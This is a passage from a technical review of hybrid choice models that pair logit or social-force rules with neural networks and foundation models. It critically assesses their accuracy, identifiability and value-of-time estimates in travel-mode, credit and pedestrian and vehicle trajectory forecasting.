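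The fare coefficient has a different weakness because the researchers did not estimate it. They set it to −1, as Han and colleagues did in TasteNet, so that the other coefficients could be read as amounts of money. Freezing prevents the network from changing this assumed value, just as it does for the estimated coefficients. For a 30-minute ride that costs 1.50 Singapore dollars, the frozen model implies a value of time of about 7.40 dollars an hour. If the right fare coefficient were −0.5, the value of time would be twice as high.

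### Signs, masks and monotone networks

Some limits hold whatever the network learns, because they are part of the formula. To keep a cost coefficient negative, an analyst can write it as

β = −exp(θ)

and let training choose θ freely. Like the similar function in TasteNet, this rules out positive values. If cost enters the model only through this term, raising an option's price always lowers its probability. The formula does allow β to come arbitrarily close to zero, so it guarantees the direction of an effect without guaranteeing that the effect is large enough to matter.

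A mask excludes options that a person cannot choose. The analyst sets the utility of an unavailable option to minus infinity, and since exp(−∞) is zero, the softmax gives it no probability. Without a mask, a network may give some probability to a car trip for somebody who has no car. Masks can also depend on a calculation. *Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis* (2025) excludes every route whose accumulated cost exceeds a limit, such as a deadline or the range of an electric car's battery, and proves that the result is equivalent to an ordinary logit over the remaining routes. If the analyst wrongly excludes an option that a traveller took, the model gives that choice a probability of zero, and the log-likelihood is minus infinity.

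A monotone network can make the effect of cost nonlinear without changing its direction. If all the weights are zero or positive and every neuron's output rises with its input, the network's output can never fall when an input rises. Entering cost with a minus sign therefore ensures that the score never rises with the price. In *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) explain why many such networks use functions with an upper and a lower limit, which are harder to train, instead of the popular ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. With non-negative weights, a ReLU network can only produce curves that bend upwards. It can describe travellers who mind the tenth extra franc less than the first, but not those who ignore small increases and leave once the fare passes a certain level.

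Sartor and colleagues prove that alternating ReLU with its mirror image, which replaces positive values with zero, removes this restriction. Three hidden layers are then enough to fit any finite set of points that a monotone function could pass through. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different design. Its network takes the largest of several weighted sums in each branch, then the smallest of those values across branches. Taking a maximum or minimum can't reverse an order, so the network stays monotone.

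In the tests by Wang and colleagues, a monotone ReLU network predicted 52.6 per cent of London trips correctly, compared with 70.8 per cent for a logit. The upward bend can't fully explain the gap, because the restriction also allows straight lines, which the logit uses. The network was probably badly specified or badly trained, so this result is weak evidence about monotone networks in general. A clear disadvantage of these networks for planners is that they have no pair of coefficients to divide, so an analyst has to calculate the value of time separately for each person and trip.

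### Penalties on artificial data points

Haj-Yahia, Mansour and Toledo (2025), in *Incorporating domain knowledge in deep neural networks for discrete choice models*, leave the network's design alone and change what training rewards. They generate artificial trips at regular steps of time and cost, including combinations that are rare in the data. These trips need no recorded choice, because the analyst uses them only to test the direction of the model's response. For the effect of an option's own cost, the loss is

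Loss = −log-likelihood + λ · Σᵣ max(0, [P(xᵣ + ε) − P(xᵣ)] / ε)

Here xᵣ is an artificial trip, ε is a small increase in the option's cost and P is the probability of choosing the option. If the probability falls as it should, the term is zero. If one more franc raises the probability from 0.52 to 0.54, the term is 0.02, and with λ = 100 it adds 2 to the loss. Similar terms cover the option's time, and the effects of its time and cost on the other options.

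On the Swissmetro survey, they added the penalties to an ordinary network and to one that scores each option from its own attributes and the traveller's characteristics.

| Model | Test accuracy | Test log-likelihood per answer | Cases where a higher car cost attracts drivers | Negative values of Swissmetro time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 70.0% | −0.679 | 22.5% | 31.4% |
| Network with penalties | 71.4% | −0.688 | 0.1% | 0.6% |
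| Separate scores | 70.8% | −0.686 | 12.2% | 8.9% |
| Separate scores with penalties | 70.8% | −0.694 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Logit | 66.8% | −0.762 | 0% | 0% |

The penalties remove most but not all of the absurd responses. Even with them, a higher Swissmetro fare makes the car less attractive in 9.2 per cent of cases in the ordinary network. A response can also have the correct sign but an implausible size. In the network with separate scores and penalties, the median value of Swissmetro time is 42 francs an hour but the mean is 251, because the effect of cost is close to zero for some travellers.

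Haj-Yahia and colleagues conclude that the constrained models generalise better, because their results drop less between the training and test data. But the drop is smaller mainly because these models fit the training data less well, and their test log-likelihood is slightly worse. The 1.4-point gain in accuracy amounts to about 20 answers. In an earlier version under the same title, Haj Yahia, Mansour and Toledo (2023) found that the same kind of penalty reduced test accuracy by up to 1.6 points on the same survey. The effect on accuracy is evidently small and may be positive or negative. *DIM* (2025), which measures violations against a straight line, reports a clearer benefit, with squared errors 20 to 30 per cent lower on simulated data and on ride-hailing trips in Chicago.

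The weight λ must be chosen carefully. In simulated data, 7.6 per cent of the unconstrained network's values of time were negative. At λ = 100 the share fell almost to zero with hardly any loss of fit, but much larger penalties made the forecasts sharply worse. Even with a large λ, the penalty acts only at the points where the analyst evaluates it, so it cannot rule out negative values elsewhere.

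### A frozen logit corrected by a foundation model

Wang and colleagues combine freezing, sign limits and a mask in TabFM-Logit, the hybrid whose jointly trained version lost control of its cost coefficient. The first stage fits a logit with time and cost coefficients of the form −exp(θ). The second stage freezes it and trains a small network g, with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, to correct the scores:

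Vₖ = β · xₖ + gₖ(q)

Here q is again the foundation model's list of probabilities. The last layer of g starts at zero, so the second stage begins with exactly the logit's forecasts.

The second stage needs values of q predicted without access to the answers. A foundation model of this kind takes the training data as part of its input, so it can partly look up the answers. On Swissmetro, Mitra predicted 87 per cent of the training answers correctly when they were in its input and 77 per cent when they were not. Wang and colleagues therefore divided the training data into five parts and predicted each part from the other four. They did not do this for the validation data, which they used to decide when to stop training. On Swissmetro, the hybrid's confidence was less reliable than the logit's until they recalibrated it on predictions for unseen answers.

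Their first proposition is that the correction leaves the value of time unchanged as long as the analyst holds q fixed. The proof takes two lines:

∂Vₖ/∂timeₖ = β_time + 0 and ∂Vₖ/∂costₖ = β_cost + 0, because gₖ(q) is constant when q is constant.

Dividing the first by the second gives β_time / β_cost, which is the logit's value of time.

This holds for any foundation model and any correction network, however large the correction, but only if the user holds q fixed. The model does not enforce this, since time and cost are among the foundation model's inputs.

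### Accuracy for new people and for familiar ones

The fairest test of accuracy uses people who are not in the training data. Wang and colleagues split the Swissmetro answers by respondent and the London trips by household. They split the wearables survey by person throughout.

| Test accuracy | Swissmetro, Mitra | Swissmetro, TabPFN | London, Mitra | Wearables, Mitra | Wearables, TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
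| Logit | 64.8% | 64.8% | 71.7% | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| Two-stage hybrid | 70.5% | 71.6% | 73.2% | 66.1% | 66.4% |
| Foundation model alone | 69.8% | 72.5% | 73.8% | 67.1% | 67.0% |

The hybrid beats the logit in every comparison, and all the 95 per cent intervals for its lead exclude zero. The intervals are wide on Swissmetro, where the test set has only 178 people. With Mitra, the lead there is 5.7 points, with an interval from 2.6 to 9.2. Compared with the foundation model alone, the hybrid is between 1.0 point worse and 0.7 points better, and only the one-point loss on wearables with Mitra is clearly different from zero. Freezing therefore keeps most of the improvement over the logit, but all of that improvement comes from the foundation model. When Wang and colleagues instead trained a logit to imitate the foundation model's predictions, it did no better than an ordinary logit.

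They also repeated the transport tests with random splits, as most earlier studies of Swissmetro had done. Every Swissmetro respondent in the test data then also appeared in the training data, and the hybrid's lead over the logit rose to 12.6 points with Mitra and 11.3 with TabPFN. About half of the apparent gain therefore came from training on other answers by the same people. The logit's accuracy hardly changed, while Mitra's fell from 77.7 per cent on the random split to 69.8 per cent on new people.

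*Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) found a similar effect in records of yoghurt purchases. TabPFN's predictions improved most when the data identified which shopper had made each purchase. The foundation models received no such label on Swissmetro, but a person's age, income, luggage, season ticket and trip together nearly identify them. The London lead shrank much less, from 2.1 points to 1.5, although four fifths of the test trips in the random split came from people in the training data. This is probably because a Londoner's trips differ more from each other than Swissmetro's nine survey questions about the same journey do.

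### What happens when a price changes

Foundation models do not reliably predict what happens when prices change. On the wearables data, raising a device's price lowered its predicted probability in only 41 per cent of cases with TabPFN and 46 per cent with Mitra. TabPFN's predictions also implied that buyers would have to be paid 10.50 dollars to accept a useful extra function, whereas the logit implies they would pay 42 dollars for it. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in an earlier paper, *Auditing and Fixing Economic Validity in Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice*, that Mitra responded correctly to cost on just 51 per cent of London trips. They suggest that it confuses the characteristics of people who choose an option with their reasons for choosing it. If wealthy people take expensive trips, a model that only learns correlations may treat a high price as a sign that somebody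 will travel.

The hybrid avoids this while q is fixed, because a price change then acts only through the frozen logit. Wang and colleagues tested what happens when q is not fixed by raising one price at a time by 10 per cent and rerunning the foundation model on the new prices. The table shows the change in that option's predicted share, in percentage points.

| Option that becomes dearer | Logit | Hybrid, q fixed | Hybrid, q recomputed | Foundation model alone |
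|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swissmetro (Mitra) | −1.56 | −0.95 | −5.99 | −6.33 |
| Car, Swissmetro survey (Mitra) | −1.10 | −0.65 | −1.66 | −1.27 |
| Driving in London (Mitra) | −0.29 | −0.23 | +0.01 | +0.98 |
| First wearable (TabPFN) | −4.78 | −4.02 | −3.44 | +4.37 |

Across the Swissmetro survey, the response with recomputed q was 2.6 to 8.3 times as large as with fixed q, and close to that of the foundation model alone. The value of time also differed from the logit's by a median of 10 to 38 per cent, depending on the option and the foundation model. For driving in London, the hybrid inherited the wrong direction in eight of ten runs.

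So the same hybrid can produce two different forecasts for the same fare increase. A railway that planned the increase with q fixed would expect to lose about one percentage point of its share. If it then entered the new fares as ordinary data for the next forecast, the foundation model would process them, q would change, and the predicted loss would be six points. The readable ratio applies only when q is fixed, but the accuracy in the tests came from the complete predictor, in which q can change. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also tried mixing fixed and recomputed q, but they have no validated rule for choosing the proportions. Leaving time and cost out of the foundation model's inputs would make the guarantee unconditional, though the forecasts would probably be less accurate.

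Even with fixed q, the guarantee covers ratios and directions but not the size of a response. The hybrid's predicted changes are 48 to 90 per cent as large as the logit's. Its correction pushes many probabilities towards zero or one, where a given change in the score changes the probability less. In the L-MNL, the time and cost coefficients grew as the network explained more of the noise, which offset this effect. The hybrid's coefficients are frozen, so it probably understates how many people would respond to a price.

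### A wrong first stage stays wrong

Two-stage training keeps the first stage's estimates, including any errors in them. On Swissmetro, the value of time in the L-MNL was far below the plain logit's, most likely because the plain logit left out travel class and who paid for the ticket. If Sifringer and colleagues had fitted the logit first and then frozen it, their network could have used those variables to predict choices but not to correct the value of time.

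The two papers on this hybrid show how much depends on the first stage.

| Value of time per hour | Earlier paper | Later paper |
|---|---|---|
| Swissmetro survey | 79.7 francs | 91.6 francs |
| London public transport | £1.76 | £19.80 |
| Driving in London | £18.30 | £39.00 |

The earlier paper used a sample of 10,000 London trips and the later one used all 81,086, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain an elevenfold difference for public transport. In both papers, the hybrid reproduced its logit's figure exactly and passed every test of direction. Wang and colleagues cite a range of £5 to £20 for London commuters, so at least one of the two public transport figures is probably wrong. Checks on the second stage could not have shown which.

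The remedy is to improve the first stage before freezing it, for instance by adding the missing variables to the logit. Wang and colleagues note that a TasteNet could also replace the logit, which would preserve a separate value of time for each person.

### When the frozen part supplies little of the forecast

A frozen part can also keep its meaning and still have little influence on the result. In *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026) fit a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, then train boosted decision trees to predict the regression's errors. The boosted trees are not a neural network, but they are just as hard to read. On a Taiwanese dataset, the hybrid has an AUC of 0.776, which is 0.057 higher than the regression alone and practically the same as boosted trees alone.

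The regression's share of each person's prediction is its probability divided by the sum of that probability and the size of the correction. This share reaches 90 per cent for only 6.3 per cent of the people in the test data. The figure is 6.4 per cent in a second dataset, used to predict who has a bank account in four East African countries. A lender could therefore explain very few decisions from the regression's coefficients alone.

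Kanziga and colleagues call a prediction machine-driven when the regression's share of it is below 70 per cent. In the East African data, this happens more often for people with no more than primary education than for better educated people, by 32 percentage points, and more often for rural people than for urban people, by 18. Some of this gap may come from the measure itself. A correction of 0.03 leaves the regression with a share of 97 per cent if its probability was 0.90, but only 63 per cent if it was 0.05. Groups in which few people have bank accounts will tend to get low probabilities, and so low shares, even when their corrections are no larger than anyone else's. Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge that the measure favours high probabilities and suggest comparing the two parts on the scale of the scores instead.

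## Forecasting pedestrians by choosing a move and then refining it

The hybrid by Kothari and colleagues uses a choice model to select a rough step, then adds a neural correction. The correction is needed because a pedestrian can step almost anywhere, whereas a travel survey offers only a few named options, and a self-driving car needs the person's position in metres, several seconds ahead. The choice model comes from transport engineers, who in the 2000s wrote rules for how people walk and estimated the weight of each rule from video.

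### Rules of walking estimated from video

*Simulation of Pedestrian Behaviour using a Discrete Choice Model* (Antonini, Bierlaire and Weber, 2004) treats each step as a choice among 33 moves, which combine 11 directions with three speeds (half, the same as, or one and a half times the current speed). The grid of moves turns with the walker and stretches as they speed up.

One rule measures how occupied a direction is by adding up 1/distance for everyone in it. If two people stand two and four metres from the end of a move, the sum is 0.75. The fitted coefficient is −0.147, so these two people lower the move's score by 0.11. Turning lowers the score by 0.028 per degree, so a 20-degree turn to avoid them would lower it by 0.56, or by twice as much if the destination lay straight ahead. Walking on would therefore score higher than turning.

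In *Capturing interactions in pedestrian walking behavior in a discrete choice framework*, Antonini and Bierlaire (2006) replaced the occupancy rule with two more specific rules, one for following a leader and one for avoiding a collision. Kothari and colleagues use all three rules.

| Rule | What it measures | Effect on a move's score | Used in the hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep direction | Angle between the move and the current heading | Larger angles lower it | Yes |
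| Avoid occupied space | Sum of 1/distance to the people in that direction | More or closer people lower it | Yes |
| Follow a leader | Speed of the nearest person walking in nearly the same direction | A faster leader favours speeding up, a slower one slowing down | Yes |
| Avoid collisions | Distance, speed and heading of the most directly oncoming person | A closer or faster person lowers it | Yes |
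| Head for the destination | Distance and angle from the move to the destination | Detours lower it | No |
| Free acceleration | The walker's current speed | Fast walkers are less likely to speed up | No |

*Specification, estimation and validation of a pedestrian walking behaviour model* (Robin, Antonini and colleagues, 2008) fitted rules of this kind to 9,281 steps by 190 people at a crossing in Sendai, Japan. The log-likelihood was −13,945, compared with −17,972 for a model based only on how often people make each move. The geometric mean of the probability given to the actual step was therefore 0.22, compared with 0.14 for the simpler model and 0.03 for guessing.

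The rules work less well for changes of speed. In an earlier version with almost the same title, Antonini, Bierlaire and colleagues (2007) applied a model fitted to Swiss and Japanese data to a walking experiment in the Netherlands. It predicted directions well, but it predicted that people would slow down in about 5,500 of 47,471 steps, and they slowed down in only 51. The researchers suggest that the volunteers' instructions affected their behaviour, and that the model predicted slowing because the Dutch participants walked faster.

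These models also need each person's destination. Robin and colleagues used the person's position in the last frame of the video. Relying on a known destination is reasonable when simulating a building, where the user assigns one to every simulated person, but a car does not have that information about a pedestrian. Kothari and colleagues omitted the destination rule.

### From a chosen anchor to a position

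The hybrid first rotates the scene so that the pedestrian faces a fixed direction. It then lays out 15 candidate moves, called anchors, which combine five directions with three speeds. The rules give anchor k the score

uₖ = β_dir · dirₖ + β_occ · occₖ + β_col · colₖ + β_acc · L_acc,ₖ + β_dec · L_dec,ₖ

The first three terms cover keeping direction, avoiding occupied space and avoiding collisions. The two L terms cover a leader who speeds up or slows down. Training fits the β's, but Kothari and colleagues take the exponents in the rules from the earlier walking models.

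Two neural terms then adjust the score, as in the L-MNL:

sₖ = uₖ + hₖ + pₖ

Here h comes from the person's past movement and p from the people nearby. A softmax turns the 15 scores into probabilities. The following example uses invented numbers and only three of the anchors. Someone is approaching head-on, and the other rules contribute nothing.

| Anchor | Keep direction | Avoid collisions | Neural terms | Total | Probability |
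|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on, same speed | 0 | −1.2 | +0.4 | −0.8 | 0.30 |
| Left, same speed | −0.5 | 0 | +0.1 | −0.4 | 0.45 |
| Straight on, slower | 0 | −0.9 | −0.1 | −1.0 | 0.25 |

The model picks the left turn because the collision rule lowers the scores of both ways of going straight on by more than turning lowers the score of the left turn, as the table shows.

The network also produces a correction μ for each anchor, in metres, along with an estimate of how uncertain the resulting position is. The forecast is

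new position = last position + aₖ + μₖ

where aₖ is the anchor's own displacement. Each time step lasts 0.4 seconds, so someone walking at 1.25 metres per second covers half a metre. If the left anchor points 20 degrees to the side, it ends 0.47 metres ahead and 0.17 metres to the left. A correction of −0.03 and +0.05 metres moves the forecast to 0.44 ahead and 0.22 to the left.

The training loss uses only the anchor closest to the step the person took. It falls when the model gives that anchor a higher probability and places the corrected position closer to the true one. Each anchor's correction is trained only on steps that ended near that anchor, which tends to keep corrections small, but the loss does not directly penalize large ones. A correction of 0.17 metres to the right would cancel the left turn in the example, and the rules would then explain a turn that is not in the forecast.

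To forecast a path, the model repeats this procedure 12 times, covering 4.8 seconds. After each step, it uses the predicted positions of everyone in the scene as input for the next. A complete path therefore has one explanation for each of the 12 steps, and the later ones describe reactions to the neighbours' predicted positions.

### What the rule weights can tell an analyst

Kothari and colleagues illustrate the explanations with three scenes. In one, the network favours a constant speed, but a person close ahead makes the leader rule strong enough to outweigh it, so the model predicts that the pedestrian will slow down. In a similar scene, the leader rule is weaker and the network's contribution outweighs it. An engineer can compare the contributions this way for any single step.

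The division between the rules' contribution and the network's is harder to interpret, because the network receives the same neighbours as the rules, in a grid of 16 by 16 cells that are each 0.6 metres wide. The L-MNL requires the two parts to share no inputs, yet Kothari and colleagues cite it as the reason their model stays interpretable. In the example, the collision rule could contribute −0.2 instead of −1.2 to the first anchor, and the network −0.6 instead of +0.4. The forecast would be the same, but the explanation would attribute avoiding the collision to the network.

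The weight for keeping direction, β_dir, has another problem because the grid turns with the pedestrian. An anchor's angle to the current heading is therefore the same in every scene, so the rule adds a fixed number to each anchor's score. If the neural terms also include a constant for each anchor, as neural layers usually do, β_dir is no more identifiable than the car constant in the Swissmetro hybrid.

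Kothari and colleagues do not publish the fitted weights, so nobody can check whether their signs make sense. They also do not test the model without its rules. The nearest comparison is with MinK, a network that outputs several positions directly, but it lacks the anchors as well as the rules, so the comparison does not show what the rules contribute. MinK's average error on real data was 0.68 metres, compared with 0.62 for the hybrid, and it predicted twice as many collisions.

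### Testing the accuracy claim

Kothari and colleagues say their model explains its predictions "without compromising the accuracy". They tested it on TrajNet++, a collection of about 200,000 scenes in which people interact. None of the pedestrians being forecast collides with anyone in the recordings, so any collision the model predicts is a mistake.

The main baseline is Social LSTM, a recurrent network that processes each person's path step by step and shares information between neighbours. Social GAN learns to generate paths that a second network cannot tell from real ones. A "winner-takes-all" network outputs several paths and is trained only on the error of the one closest to the true path. The table gives results on real data.

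| Model | ADE / FDE, metres | Predicted collisions | Best of three paths, ADE / FDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social LSTM | 0.57 / 1.24 | 5.5% | single path only |
| Social LSTM, direction-normalised | 0.62 / 1.32 | 4.5% | single path only |
| Social GAN | 0.66 / 1.45 | 5.9% | 0.51 / 1.08 |
| Social GAN, direction-normalised | 0.64 / 1.38 | 4.0% | 0.51 / 1.07 |
| Winner-takes-all | 0.65 / 1.46 | 5.1% | 0.49 / 1.05 |
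| Winner-takes-all, direction-normalised | 0.63 / 1.38 | 4.4% | 0.54 / 1.15 |
| Hybrid | 0.62 / 1.32 | 4.2% | 0.58 / 1.24 |

The hybrid is less accurate than the ordinary Social LSTM by the usual distance measures. Its average error is 5 centimetres larger, or about 9 per cent, and its final error is 8 centimetres larger. But it predicts fewer collisions, 4.2 per cent against 5.5, so its pedestrians behave more plausibly around other people.

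Most of this trade-off comes from direction normalisation rather than the rules. The choice grid requires this step, which rotates the scene at every time step so that the pedestrian always faces the same way. Without it, a network has to learn separately that people walking north and people walking east avoid an oncoming neighbour in the same way. When Kothari and colleagues added normalisation to Social LSTM and changed nothing else, its distance errors became identical to the hybrid's and its collision rate fell to 4.5 per cent. The anchors, rules and corrections together account for the remaining difference of 0.3 points in collision rate. The published spread for the ordinary LSTM's collision rate is 0.19 points, so even this difference may be partly chance.

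Normalisation reduced collisions in all five baselines tested on real data, but it increased the average distance error in three of them and reduced it in two. One plausible reason for the increases is that rotating the scene removes the absolute direction of travel, which can indicate where people in a particular place tend to go.

The hybrid's distance error is no larger than that of a network with the same normalisation. But a designer who doesn't need a choice grid can leave the normalisation out and get a smaller error. For that designer, making the first stage interpretable adds 5 centimetres to the error.

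The hybrid compares less favourably when scored on the best of three paths. Its average error falls only from 0.62 to 0.58 metres, while the winner-takes-all network's falls from 0.65 to 0.49. The best of the hybrid's three paths is on average slightly further from the truth than Social LSTM's single path. The hybrid's alternatives apparently cover the possibilities poorly, which matters for a vehicle that has to prepare for several possible movements. Ranking the anchors by probability gives a reason for each alternative but does not make them different enough.

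On simulated crowds, the hybrid beats all ordinary baselines, with an average error of 0.22 metres and collisions in 0.4 per cent of scenes. A simple normalised LSTM does better still, with an average error of 0.20 metres and collisions in 0.1 per cent of scenes.

### Choosing among nine moves near an automated vehicle

*From GEV to ResLogit* (Al-Haideri and Farooq, 2026) applies a choice model to pedestrians crossing between junctions near an automated vehicle. The model predicts only the pedestrian's move over the next second and does not refine it with a correction in metres. The nine possible moves combine slowing down, keeping the same speed or speeding up with turning left, going straight or turning right. The data come from nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public collections of recordings from automated vehicles. The study uses 2,693 of the 3,303 extracted steps, leaving out those that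 fell outside the grid or had no next position.

They wanted to know how best to represent the similarity between neighbouring moves, a version of the red bus problem. They compared a plain logit with four spatial versions of the nested logit, in which nearby moves share nests, and with ResLogit, whose layers let one move's score affect another's.

| Model | Knows the destination | Mean log-likelihood in training |
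|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | No | −2.197 |
| Logit | No | −2.147 |
| Best spatial nested logit | No | −2.137 |
| ResLogit | Yes | −1.716 |

Al-Haideri and Farooq conclude that ResLogit's learned corrections capture the similarity between moves better than nests designed by an analyst. ResLogit seems to win easily, but the comparison changes both the model and its inputs. Only ResLogit received two variables that describe how close each move brings the pedestrian to the destination and how directly it points there. A logit with these variables, or a ResLogit without them, would separate the two effects, but the published comparison includes neither.

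The destination is also information from the future, which a vehicle would not have when making a forecast. As in the work by Robin and colleagues, it is the last position in the recording. At the last usable step of each recording, the destination is the position the model has to predict, so the move that ends closest to it is almost always the right answer. The destination reveals less at earlier steps, but knowing where a pedestrian will be in a few seconds still helps a good deal in predicting the next second.

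Judging by the fitted coefficients, pedestrians' choices seem to depend mainly on the destination. The coefficient is −3.18 (standard error 0.80) for distance to the destination and −1.28 (standard error 0.39) for direction. No other coefficient differs reliably from zero. For example, the coefficient for front collision risk is 0.036 (standard error 0.33). Al-Haideri and Farooq interpret its positive sign to mean that people slow down when a vehicle approaches from the front, but these data are just as compatible with the opposite. ResLogit's layers can also alter the effect of any coefficient.

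To investigate the weak results, Al-Haideri and Farooq generated artificial choices from the fitted model and estimated the model again on those choices. The coefficients came out close to the originals, with much smaller standard errors. This shows that the procedure can recover the model's own assumptions from enough data, but not that pedestrians follow them. Their paper describes the test as a check of internal consistency, not a validation.

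On test data, ResLogit's mean log-likelihood drops to −1.841. It ranks the correct move first in 32 per cent of cases and among its top three in 67 per cent. Random guessing would achieve 11 and 33 per cent, and always predicting that the pedestrian continues straight on at the same speed would be right about 20 per cent of the time on the full dataset. These are useful improvements, but a forecaster not given the pedestrian's future destination would probably do worse.

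Most of ResLogit's mistakes fall on neighbouring moves, which Al-Haideri and Farooq consider less dangerous for a vehicle's planning. Judging errors this way is sensible, but the standard is easy to meet on such a small grid. If diagonal moves count as neighbours, 40 of the 72 possible confusions between two different moves involve neighbours, so more than half of random mistakes would also fall on neighbouring moves.

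This was also a weak test of the spatial nests. Without the destination, the logit gives the actual move an average probability of about 0.117, barely above the 0.111 from guessing, and how a model groups the moves makes little difference when it can hardly distinguish them. Kothari and colleagues may therefore still have lost accuracy by using a plain logit for their 15 anchors, even though nesting gained little here.

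### Forces instead of choices

Other hybrids start from the Social Force model, in which the destination pulls a pedestrian forward while other people and obstacles push them away. The model produces continuous movement directly, without a list of anchors. In *Generating Reliable and Efficient Predictions of Human Motion*, Antonucci, Rosati Papini and colleagues (2020) built these equations into the structure of a network, so that training only had to find their parameters. A small set of simulated paths was enough to train it, and they report acceptable accuracy in situations quite different from the training data.

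Yue, Manocha and Wang (2022), in *Human Trajectory Prediction via Neural Social Physics*, give neural networks a larger role. A pedestrian's acceleration is the sum of three forces, for the goal, other people and obstacles. The first is

F_goal = (desired velocity − current velocity) / τ

where the desired velocity is the remaining distance to the goal divided by the remaining time, and τ is how long the person takes to adjust. The push from a neighbour at distance r has the strength

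k · exp(−r / r_col)

where r_col is a fixed distance that sets how quickly the push fades. Suppose someone walks at 1 metre per second with 6 metres and 4 seconds left. The desired speed is 1.5, and with τ = 0.5 seconds the goal accelerates them by 1 metre per second squared. If a person stands one metre ahead, with k = 2 and r_col = 1 metre, the push back is 0.74, which leaves a net acceleration of 0.26.

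Two networks set new values of τ and k at each moment, much as TasteNet sets a traveller's coefficients, so an engineer can read the values but can't see why the networks produced them. Another network adds a random correction to the resulting position. Yue and colleagues train the parts in stages, starting with the goal force, and freeze all the forces before adding the correction. As in other two-stage designs, the correction can still offset the frozen forces in the forecast.

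Another network proposes the goal, which is where the person might end up. The desired velocity is always set to cover the remaining distance in the remaining time, so the goal largely determines where the path ends. Much of the accuracy at the last step may therefore depend on a network with no interpretable parameters. Yue and colleagues report errors 5.56 to 70 per cent lower than the previous best results on six datasets, and more plausible paths in crowds two to five times as dense as the test data. The results in dense crowds are better evidence for the equations than the lower errors are, because a rule about repulsion can still apply in a crowd unlike any in the training data.

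According to *Recent Deep Learning in Crowd Behaviour Analysis* (2025), later versions add Bayesian methods or symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data.

A social force can also guide a network without producing the movement itself. *TPK* (Baden, Abouelazm and colleagues, 2025) uses one to calculate how important each neighbour should be to a pedestrian, cyclist or driver. One version multiplies the network's own importance scores by these values and rescales the results to sum to one. If the network gives two neighbours 0.7 and 0.3, and the social force gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the combined scores are 0.21 and 0.79. In another version, the network learns how much weight to give the social force. The network could then learn to ignore it completely, so a penalty keeps the combined scores close to those from the social force.

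They also limit predictions to physically possible movements. They acknowledge that this slightly reduces accuracy, but it removes impossible paths that occur in both the baseline's forecasts and the recorded data. A small increase in measured error can therefore mean that the model no longer reproduces faults in the recordings.

### Pedestrian forecasting in 2026

The baselines that Kothari and colleagues used are now old. Most newer work reports results on ETH/UCY, a set of five filmed scenes. *On Improving Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction with CVAE* (2026) describes the usual test, in which a model observes 3.2 seconds of movement and predicts 20 possible paths for the next 4.8 seconds, and only the best path is scored. Of the two best models in *Controllable Crowd Generation through World-Model Planning* (2026), one has an average error of 0.20 metres and a final error of 0.32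 metres, and the other has an average error of 0.21 metres and a final error of 0.29 metres.

Single-path forecasts have improved too. *Real-Time Human Trajectory Prediction from RGB-D for Mobile Robots Using Bi-Mamba* (2026) reports errors of 0.29 and 0.51 metres for its network, against 0.40 and 0.77 for STGAT, a 2019 network. The newer network's forecasts follow straight paths closely but round off sharp turns. *Envisioning the Future, One Step at a Time* (2026) presents a model that works directly on camera images and is competitive with established ETH/UCY methods without training on those scenes.

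These errors can't be compared directly with the hybrid's 0.62 metres, because TrajNet++ selects scenes in which people have to react to each other. But the hybrid matched a normalised version of a 2016 network design, so we can't infer that the same rules could be added to a current forecaster without losing accuracy.

Networks can also reduce collisions without interpretable rules, so the social anchors model's lower collision rate is not an advantage unique to choice models. *TIGFlow-GRPO* (2026) trains a forecaster with rewards for better behaviour. The forecaster predicts fewer collisions than MoFlow, an earlier neural model, in 23 of 24 combinations of dataset and forecast length.

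Some recent designs give parts of the network a stated role. *A Unified Framework for Trajectory Prediction with Explicit Planning and Reaction Decomposition* (2026) separates a person's planned path from their reaction to others, and reduces the final error on ETH/UCY by 7.2 per cent compared with the same model without this split. This comparison is closer to a matched baseline than any in the social anchors paper. It suggests that a meaningful structure can improve accuracy, although knowing the purpose of a stage is much less informative than being able to interpret a coefficient.

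Old benchmark scores need careful reading. *Seeing Beyond the Next Step* (2026) uses corrected error figures for Trajectron++, a widely used baseline, because its original code contained an evaluation bug. Good scores on ETH/UCY may also be a poor guide to accuracy in other places. *ACME* (2026) tested six forecasters on new recordings from several cultures, counting only the best of 20 predicted paths. Their average errors were about 0.1 metres higher than on ETH/UCY, and their final errors 0.15 metres higher. Without people who were standing still or barely moving, the increases were 0.38 and 0.72 metres.

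## Forecasting vehicles by choosing a goal and then drawing the path

The pedestrian hybrid chooses a new anchor every 0.4 seconds. *Interpretable Goal-Based model for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Interactive Scenarios* (Ghoul, Yahiaoui and colleagues, 2023) uses a choice model only once per forecast, to predict roughly where a car will be in three seconds. A neural network then draws the path. Ghoul and colleagues say their model explains its predictions "without compromising the accuracy". Unlike Kothari and colleagues, they also tested the same network without the choice model, so their claim can be checked against a matched baseline.

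### Fifteen goals and six paths

The model places 15 possible goals on a grid that fans out around the car's direction of travel. In one version, the grid stretches with the car's current speed. The other version uses the same grid for every car, based on the average speed in the training data, 5.83 metres per second. The choice model gives goal k the utility

uₖ = β_dir · dirₖ + β_occ · occₖ + β_col · colₖ

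The three terms are the pedestrian rules for keeping direction, avoiding occupied space and avoiding collisions. The model adds a neural score zₖ to each utility, and a softmax turns the 15 totals into probabilities.

To produce the neural scores, a recurrent network first summarises each vehicle's past movement. The model arranges these summaries on a grid that covers 10 metres behind the car, 40 metres ahead and 25 metres to each side. It then applies 15 attention heads, one per goal, each of which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The six goals with the highest totals go to a decoder, another recurrent network, which outputs six paths and a probability for each.

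Training minimises the sum of three losses:

Loss = −log p(k*) + minₗ [−Σₜ log dₗ(yₜ)] − log P(l*)

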